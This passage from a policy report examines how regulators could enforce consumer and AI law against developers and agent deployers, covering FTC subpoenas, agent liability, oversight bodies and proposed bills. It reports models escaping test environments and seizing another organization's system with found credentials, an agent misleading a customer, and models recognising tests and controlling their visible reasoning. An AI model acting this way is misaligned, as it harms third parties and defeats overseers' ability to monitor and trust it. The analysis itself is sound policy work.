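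The FTC has not published a detailed legal theory, but the documents it requested fit both deception and unfairness claims under Section 5. Marketing materials and privacy policies would help it prove deception. For example, the FTC could compare a company's claim that it tested dangerous models in sealed environments with internal messages showing that engineers knew the environments were open. Incident records would be more useful for an unfairness claim, because the owner of a hacked computer has usually seen no advertisement and could not have avoided the harm.

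The FTC has used its unfairness authority this way in cases about data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the agency proceed against a hotel company whose weak security had exposed customers' data. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order against a medical laboratory because the order required reasonable security without specifying what that meant. An order requiring a developer to contain its models "reasonably" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would need engineers who could specify the precautions and later check that the developer had taken them.

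Anthropic disclosed more about its own incidents while preparing to go public. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, describes four models that got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organization's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data.

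Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, suspended some of its cybersecurity tests, and found no evidence of models trying to evade human oversight. Those steps might persuade the FTC to ask for less, but they do not settle whether the company should have checked the connection first.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The company said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Its IPO filing also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

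Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm that warning. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena and the FTC said that people at other AI companies had also been told to testify. Still, an agency whose leaders the president can remove at will has little protection against pressure to single out a company, or against the suspicion that it has done so.

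Reviewing documents alone could occupy a small team for a long time. If two companies each handed over a million documents and software ruled out 95% of them, people would still have to read 100,000. At 50 an hour, that would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one lawyer. Questioning witnesses and testing models would take additional time.

### An agent that misleads a customer

At a Reuters event in September 2026, Ferguson said companies were talking about agents as if they were people in order to avoid responsibility for them. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest statement yet from an administration official on liability for agents.

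Suppose the furniture retailer tells its agent to answer questions, complete sales and keep cancellations low. A customer asks whether she can return a $900 sofa. The store's policy allows returns within 14 days, but the agent tells her she has 60 and takes her order. On day 30 the retailer refuses to take the sofa back.

Deception does not require intent, so the agent's answer can qualify even though nobody at the retailer meant to lie. It would mislead a reasonable customer, and the return period matters to someone spending $900. In Ferguson's view, the retailer is responsible for the agent much as it would be for a salesperson. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and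 awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

It is harder to say whether the model's developer is also liable. If the developer sold the model as reliable on store policies while its own tests showed that the model often made them up, it may have deceived the retailer. If the developer told the retailer to connect the agent to the written policy, and the retailer skipped that step to save money, the retailer is mostly at fault. Or the retailer may have uploaded an old policy that the agent repeated correctly. The customer would see the same answer in all three cases.

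An investigator could tell these cases apart with a log of the agent's instructions, the documents it used and the model version that ran. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan thinks the remark creates a de facto federal standard requiring companies to keep permanent records of who authorized each task and what limits applied. That probably goes too far, because a chairman's remark at a conference does not oblige anyone to keep logs, and detailed logs could be used as evidence against the company that keeps them.

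The losses may also be too small to attract the FTC. If 100,000 customers a year ask about returns and the agent misleads one in 200, it misleads 500 people. If 50 of them each end up with a $900 sofa they can't return, they lose $45,000 in total. The case becomes worth an agency's time mainly if the same model makes the same mistake at many retailers.

A customer could sue instead, but the law on private claims is unsettled. According to Almazora, Anthropic said in its filing that it is an open question whether AI systems are products or services. Section 5 applies to both, but the distinction matters in a private claim because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took care, whereas a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless.

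### Ferguson's earlier dissent

Ferguson's position on agents can be reconciled with his Rytr dissent. In 2024 he objected to punishing a developer for its customers' potential misuse of a writing tool. In that case, the customer who asked for a fake review gave the tool its instructions. The furniture retailer is in the same position, because it chose to deploy the agent to shoppers and gave it instructions.

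His comparison with a tool works less well when an agent does something nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineers gave their model a test task and did not tell it to take over another organization's system. To hold Anthropic responsible, the FTC would have to argue that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as checking that the test environment was offline. The burden of that check would have been small compared with the harm it could prevent, which helps an unfairness claim.

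But in his dissent, Ferguson also demanded proof of substantial injury. The model viewed one person's data and changed settings on one system, and Anthropic could reasonably argue that this was not substantial injury. The FTC might find more victims in the company's records. Otherwise, it may do better with a deception claim, if Anthropic made safety promises that its testing did not meet.

Consumer protection law may apply to more of what AI agents do than hacking law does. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If an agent does this and no employee intended it to, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

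### What outsiders can see

An evaluator with access to a company's records can learn things that customers and rival companies can't. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

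Anthropic did not publish most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers can't weigh it against evidence they haven't seen. Someone who had only the August report would have underestimated the pace.

Faster progress does not violate Section 5, but the episode resembles a problem the FTC would face in a consumer case. The agency could demand the unpublished material, which it would generally have to keep confidential. It would then need people who could tell whether an internal measurement supported a public claim. METR has such people, but the FTC is investigating METR too. Anthropic chose to give METR access to its data, and developers may share less with evaluators if they come to expect that whatever they share will reach a regulator.

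Testing the models directly has also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when told to do so. The institute said that other methods could not yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. It also runs alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In one of them, an unreleased Claude model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such a test.

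A model may, but need not, behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model makes false claims about a product in 1% of ordinary conversations and in 0.1% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 96% of an investigator's tests, she will measure a rate of about 0.14%, roughly a seventh of the rate in ordinary conversations.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A chatbot may also behave differently when tested, so an agency could study records of real conversations instead of relying on its own questions. Investigators could prove intent at Volkswagen because engineers wrote the deceptive software deliberately, but a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone having planned it.

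### The specialist AI bodies

Governments have set up specialist bodies to test advanced models, but most of these bodies do not enforce rules. The staff and pay figures here are approximate and date mainly from 2025.

| Body | Staff | Pay for technical staff | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A few dozen | Up to just under $200,000 | None of its own |
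| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 in technical roles | About £65,000 to £145,000 | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in all roles | Roughly €50,000 to €100,000 for contract specialists | Information demands, evaluations, market restrictions and fines |

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, which develops measurement methods and does not police companies. CAISI and the UK institute test models under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements can give them access to a model before its release, which an agency investigating a complaint rarely gets, but a developer can also refuse a test or limit what the testers see.

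The UK institute has built the larger technical team, partly by paying well above normal civil service rates. Its top salary is worth about $190,000, close to the US ceiling, so higher pay alone probably does not explain its larger team. Both pay far less than AI companies.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that enforces a law on developers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

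By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported, in an account carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Four months is too short a record to judge a new enforcer, and an early fine based on weak evidence would have been a bad sign.

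The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents that prompted its questions. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers models that escaped during pre-release testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the developers had meant to test them in isolation, so the Commission would have to persuade a court that an accidental escape can count as real-world testing.

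Authorities also need expertise, which the power to fine and inspect doesn't give them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes technical skill and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide, and that dividing oversight between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action. If a French shop's agent runs on an American model and misleads customers, the national authority might look first at the shop, while the evidence about the model is held by a developer that the AI Office oversees.

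### Broad consumer law and the timing of enforcement

Ferguson thinks Congress should wait for proof that existing law is inadequate before writing new AI law. The FTC's history gives that view some support, since the agency has applied the 1938 ban on deceptive practices to television advertisements, spam and now chatbots without asking Congress to define each one. The EU chose a detailed statute instead. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies widely used agents. In June 2026, EU governments approved delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

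An agency can also use a broad law to hold companies to promises they have already made. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in autumn 2026. If a developer publicly promised to test every model in isolation and did not, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. A promise only to take safety seriously would be much harder to enforce.

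The FTC could use consumer law against a dangerous test environment before any model left it, because an unfair practice can be one that is "likely to cause" substantial injury. Critics of relying on consumer law object that the FTC enforces it only after someone has been hurt, as when its order against Rite Aid came 11 years after the chain began using facial recognition. Ferguson has preferred to wait for demonstrated harm, but a different chair could act earlier.

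The larger obstacle is that the FTC usually doesn't know about the danger in time. It opened its AI investigation before the incident with the rogue OpenAI model but sent its subpoenas afterward. Section 5 does not require developers to show anyone a model before release or to report a failed test, though bills in Congress would create a regulator with power over releases. According to Curi, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide requirement in October 2026 to report incidents immediately. Immediate reports would help the FTC investigate while logs and model versions still exist, but they would still come only after an incident.

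Late enforcement is only a nuisance for the sofa customer, because the retailer can still refund her $900 and correct the agent's instructions. Other harms can't be reversed. If an agent copies a hospital's patient records and they spread online, an order against its developer will not make them private again.

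## Proposals to enlarge enforcement capacity

Most proposals to strengthen AI enforcement add capacity at one or two stages of a case, so their value depends on which stage is holding cases up. In Elena's invented regional office, funding more investigators achieved nothing because the one statistician could still analyze only 30 tools a year. None of these proposals helps if an agency's leaders refuse to bring the case.

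### Industry fees

Congress could make AI companies pay for their own oversight, as drug companies have done at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. A company that wants a drug approved pays a fee, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and aims to finish each review by a set date. Reviews became much faster, and industry fees now supply nearly half of the agency's budget. The FDA can collect the drug fees only if Congress also appropriates a minimum amount of tax money, which discourages Congress from replacing tax money with fees. Bank supervisors depend on fees even more. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, gets almost all of its funding from charges to those banks.

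A fee on AI developers could be small. If the FTC hired 50 engineers at a total cost of $300,000 each per year, it would need $15 million a year. If five developers, each with $5 billion in revenue over three years, split that cost equally, each would pay $3 million a year, or less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

An agency funded by fees from the companies it oversees may come to depend on them. The FDA negotiates its review goals with drug companies every five years, before Congress renews the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

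Banking offers a worse example. In the years before its 2008 collapse, the largest bank failure in US history, Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress abolished the office in 2010. Some lenders could choose their regulator by changing their charter. AI developers could not do this if only one federal agency oversaw them, but if five developers paid equal fees, each would supply a fifth of the agency's fee revenue. Congress could reduce their influence by fixing the fee in law and keeping the developers out of negotiations over the agency's goals.

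Fees also offer less protection from politics than they seem to. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, yet Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half in July 2025.

Fee funding would suit the EEOC poorly. A fee for each discrimination charge filed would give the agency a financial interest in continued filings, and a fee on every employer would be a new tax on millions of businesses that may never use hiring software. A fee on vendors of that software would be easier to defend.

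### Higher pay for technical staff

Special pay scales mainly help agencies at the proof stage, where they compete with consulting firms and vendors for statisticians and engineers. In 2002, Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pay more than the ordinary federal scale, after about a third of its staff had left in three years. Turnover then fell, though the end of the technology boom had also made private jobs scarcer. A House bill of January 2026, H.R. 7003, would give the Commerce Department's export-control bureau power to appoint certain staff in order to attract highly qualified experts, according to GovInfo's *Department of Commerce*.

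Raising pay for a small team would cost a modest amount. Paying ten EEOC experts $100,000 more each would cost about $1 million a year, or two-fifths of what the agency budgeted for litigation support in 2026.

Authority to offer higher pay does not ensure that an agency hires anyone. In 2014, Congress authorized the Department of Homeland Security to create a separate pay system for cybersecurity staff, but the department did not open it to applicants until November 2021. Higher pay also does not protect staff whom an agency's leaders want to dismiss. The CFPB already paid above the ordinary scale when it dismissed its technologists in 2025.

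### Reports, records and notices

Reporting requirements help agencies notice violations that nobody would complain about. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, developers report severe incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025).

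The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that large developers would register with a new official in the Commerce Department, and that all developers of the most advanced models would report "critical safety incidents". These include theft of a model and loss of control over it, whether or not anyone was hurt. Anthropic would probably have had to report that its models got out of their test environments, so the government would not have had to wait for the company's IPO filing to find out.

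The same definitions would leave out most of the cases that civil rights agencies handle. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A scoring model that wrongly rejects 80 applicants falls far below that threshold, as does an AI agent that misstates a returns policy.

Self-driving cars show how a reporting duty can work and fail. Since 2021, federal safety regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. Regulators learned of it anyway, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty. But there was video of that crash, and an agency may find it much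 harder to check a developer's account of what happened on the developer's own servers.

Employees can give regulators information that a company leaves out. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June 2026 draft, paired outside verification with whistleblower protections. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million, and its awards have passed $2 billion since the program began in 2011. A vendor's engineer who has seen a biased test result is better placed than any applicant to report it. However, an engineer at a leading AI company may own shares worth more than the award.

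Records help an investigator who later needs the version of the model used to reject a job applicant. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep hiring records for only one year, while California requires them to keep automated-decision data for four. Storing a scoring model's versions for that long is cheap, since four years of monthly versions would fit on a single memory stick if each took up one gigabyte. Storing every version of a general-purpose model costs more, but the developer could keep the versions it released and logs of how customers used them.

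Notices to applicants help only if they are specific. Elena would have learned almost nothing from a notice that the insurer "may use automated tools", but she would have had a reason to file a charge if the insurer had told her that software rejected her and that it passed 20% of men and 12% of women. Good notices would also bring the EEOC more work. After receiving notices, 15,000 people joined the Workday case, a number equal to about a sixth of the charges the agency receives in a year. An agency that can't investigate more charges should therefore start with records and reports, or group the new charges by vendor.

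### Requiring proof of testing

Under most of the laws in this field, a company can use an untested system until an agency shows that the system caused unlawful harm. Congress could instead require the company to show that it tested the system before using it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act, said that AI companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use.

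Drug and chemical law show how much the burden of proof can matter. Since 1962, drug companies have had to prove that their products work. When the FDA applied that standard to some 3,400 older products, it found more than 1,000 ineffective. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead made the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prove that an existing chemical posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years building a case against asbestos, and in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of its ban. Congress strengthened the chemical law in 2016.

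Requiring companies to test their hiring software could reduce the workload of the statistician in Elena's office. If checking a company's study took a fifth as long as analyzing a tool from scratch, the statistician could handle 150 tools a year instead of 30, and the lawyers, who can carry only 50 cases, would become the bottleneck. Some cases would need little work from either. If the insurer had no study at all, for example, an investigator could establish the violation with one letter.

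Requiring companies to test their scoring tools is the most promising change, because they have the data, the model and the money to do it. But a company could deliberately test badly. A hotel chain, for example, could test its hiring model on last year's applicants, choose the definition of good performance that makes the model look best, and file the result. Unless the agency sets minimum standards for methods and rejects studies that fall short, the requirement would become a formality, as New York City's audit rule often has. Small employers would have to rely on a vendor's study, which may not reflect their own applicants. Testing could also delay a fairer hiring model, just as economists have argued since the 1970s that the 1962 drug law kept useful medicines off the market along with useless ones.

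The strongest power in the July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and each renewal would require a fresh finding. Keeping a dangerous model off the market for a year would therefore take at least four findings after the provisional order. These requirements would protect developers from an arbitrary shutdown, but meeting them would take up much of a small staff's time.

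### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a way to oversee AI companies when agencies can't hire enough experts. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could pay market salaries and would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw licenses from those that failed.

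The FRONTIER Act would require a developer in its top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain a licensed verifier with access to its records at any time. A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, likes that the bill lets competing verifiers choose testing methods instead of fixing one in law. An expert quoted by Capitol Releases called outside evaluation a good way to build capacity beyond the executive branch.

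Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, because companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid the company's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect them. The board still found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, though it picks risky audits to inspect.

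An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better way to design audits. Factories there had to hire private pollution auditors. Working with the state's environmental regulator, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, but auditors paid by AI developers have the same incentive to please their clients.

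The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, adopts some of these protections. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. For the separate annual compliance audit, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the developer had ignored a warning from the verifier. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. But the developer would still hire its own verifier, which is the arrangement the Gujarat experiment replaced.

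The threat of losing a license may also come too late. Suppose a lenient verifier approves a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The verifier has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, while a stricter competitor loses customers. The government could act sooner only if its own staff could recognize weak verification. Staff would also have to judge every element of a verifier's plan before licensing the verifier, so the government would still need experts under the bill, though fewer of them.

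In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government, not the companies, set the safety standards. If auditors check a company only against its own commitments, they will pass a company that has committed to very little. A White House group has told developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, which may soon provide some evidence of how well outside audits work.

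### AI inside the agencies

Agencies could also use AI to do more work with their existing staff. The EEOC's 2027 technology request of $34.3 million includes AI development, and the agency plans to use AI for document review and intake, among other tasks. Its target of about 100,000 resolutions in 2027 already depends on saving a lot of staff time.

Other agencies have used such tools for longer. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes machine-learning tools that help the SEC find suspicious filings and insider trading. The EPA was experimenting with software that chooses which facilities to inspect. In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (2018), Miyuki Hino and colleagues estimated from past records, rather than a trial, that better targeting could double the number of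 water-pollution violations inspectors find, even if every facility kept some chance of an inspection.

Targeting investigations would be harder for the EEOC than for water inspectors, who have thousands of past results to learn from, because the EEOC has almost no proven cases about biased hiring models. Software trained on its old charges would learn that complaints about hiring software rarely succeed, and might put new ones in the lowest-priority class. The agency has also proposed to stop collecting the workforce reports that it could have used to decide which employers to investigate.

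Mistakes in intake would be hard to see, since a worker whose charge closes early may never learn why. Michigan ran into the risk of automated error when it used a computer system to detect unemployment fraud. A state review later found that 93% of the fraud findings the system made without human involvement were wrong. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. An investigator with ten hours per charge has little time to question a recommendation to close it. Karanicolas recommends that agencies audit their systems and retire those that don't work. The EEOC could audit its software by fully investigating a random sample of the charges the software ranks lowest.

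Companies can buy the same tools, usually sooner and in better versions. Karanicolas thinks agencies may need AI partly because the companies they regulate are becoming more sophisticated. Agencies probably gain more from AI in document review, because companies can't hide evidence among a million files as easily when software can read them all. But companies may gain more in disputes between experts. The hotel chain's expert could have an AI system try 1,000 ways of analyzing the applicants and present the one in which the racial gap disappears. An EEOC expert could run the same search and show the judge the other 999, but only with the chain's full data and money for the work, so AI makes early access to records more valuable.

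### Three bills for a new regulator

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026 to oversee the most advanced AI models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Status | Who evaluates the models | Main control |
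|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | July version in committee; revised version has no Republican sponsor | Independent verifiers | Emergency power to block; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; power to block release |

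Schiff had argued in September for putting independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until it is approved, which puts the burden on the developer. This would solve the FTC's problem of learning about dangers too late. But a slow review would also hold up safe models, and a regulator with a queue of impatient companies would face the same deadline pressure as the FDA.

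The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct view of AI models, because government evaluators would test them before a company used them, even internally. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so victims' lawyers would do some of the enforcement.

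Staffing is the weak point. Trahan's summary of the July bill mentions a new under secretary but no headcount, appropriation, industry fee or special pay scale. The SAFE AI Act would need more people. Ten evaluators at each of six developers would come to 60, more than CAISI's present staff of a few dozen, not counting the people needed to write standards and defend orders in court.

The delay before the measures take effect is also a problem. The July FRONTIER Act would give the new office 180 days to write its main rules, and developers a year to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed that bill in the middle of 2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028. Sponsors will have to reintroduce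 any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

A new regulator could also leave gaps. The July FRONTIER Act would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Federal officials could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act, which would also block new state rules on the subjects it covers. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws.

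### Would a new body meet the same limits?

A new agency would recruit from the same small pool of experts as existing agencies and depend on the same Congress for money. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that agencies need people who can test and monitor AI systems, and funding that continues after the first announcement. The president could control the new agency too, since the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who runs it.

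In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that regulators can't learn enough to write good rules for a fast-changing technology and that the largest companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rely on general laws against fraud and other harms, which courts can apply to each new technology. The worry about corporate influence is reasonable. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

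General laws, such as those against fraud, apply whether a person or a chatbot breaks them, but someone still has to discover the violation and obtain the evidence. A specialist regulator could receive incident reports and test results by law, whereas the FTC has to send subpoenas after the damage is done. It could also keep one team of engineers working on models all year, instead of leaving six agencies to hire one or two each, and lend them to the EEOC or the FTC when a case needed them. The regulator could do all of this without predicting how the technology will develop.

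The CFPB's history offers evidence both for and against creating a new agency. Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 because older bank regulators had neglected consumers. By its own count it won roughly $20 billion for consumers, and its examiners found the disparities in credit card lenders' models. Cuts since 2025 have removed much of that capacity. A new agency can therefore escape the older agencies' limits for a while, but it is most useful if companies' reporting and testing duties remain binding when its leaders lose interest and states can enforce them.

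Such a body would do little for Elena, because her insurer uses a small scoring model that none of the three bills was written to cover. She would benefit more from a testing requirement, a rule that records be kept longer, and a second statistician at the EEOC.

| Proposal | Stage it mainly relieves | Work or risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Industry fees | Any stage the agency chooses to staff | Dependence on a few payers |
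| Special pay scales | Proof | Slow hiring and political dismissals |
| Registration and incident reports | Noticing violations | Checking what companies leave out |
| Record-keeping | Gathering evidence | Choosing which company to investigate |
| Notice to affected people | Noticing violations | More charges to process |
| Duty to show testing | Proof | Rejecting weak studies |
| Licensed private verifiers | Gathering evidence and follow-up | Overseeing the verifiers |
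| AI inside agencies | Intake and document review | Wrongly closed charges; disputes between experts |
| New federal regulator | Noticing dangers and stopping releases | Staffing, political control and ordinary hiring cases |
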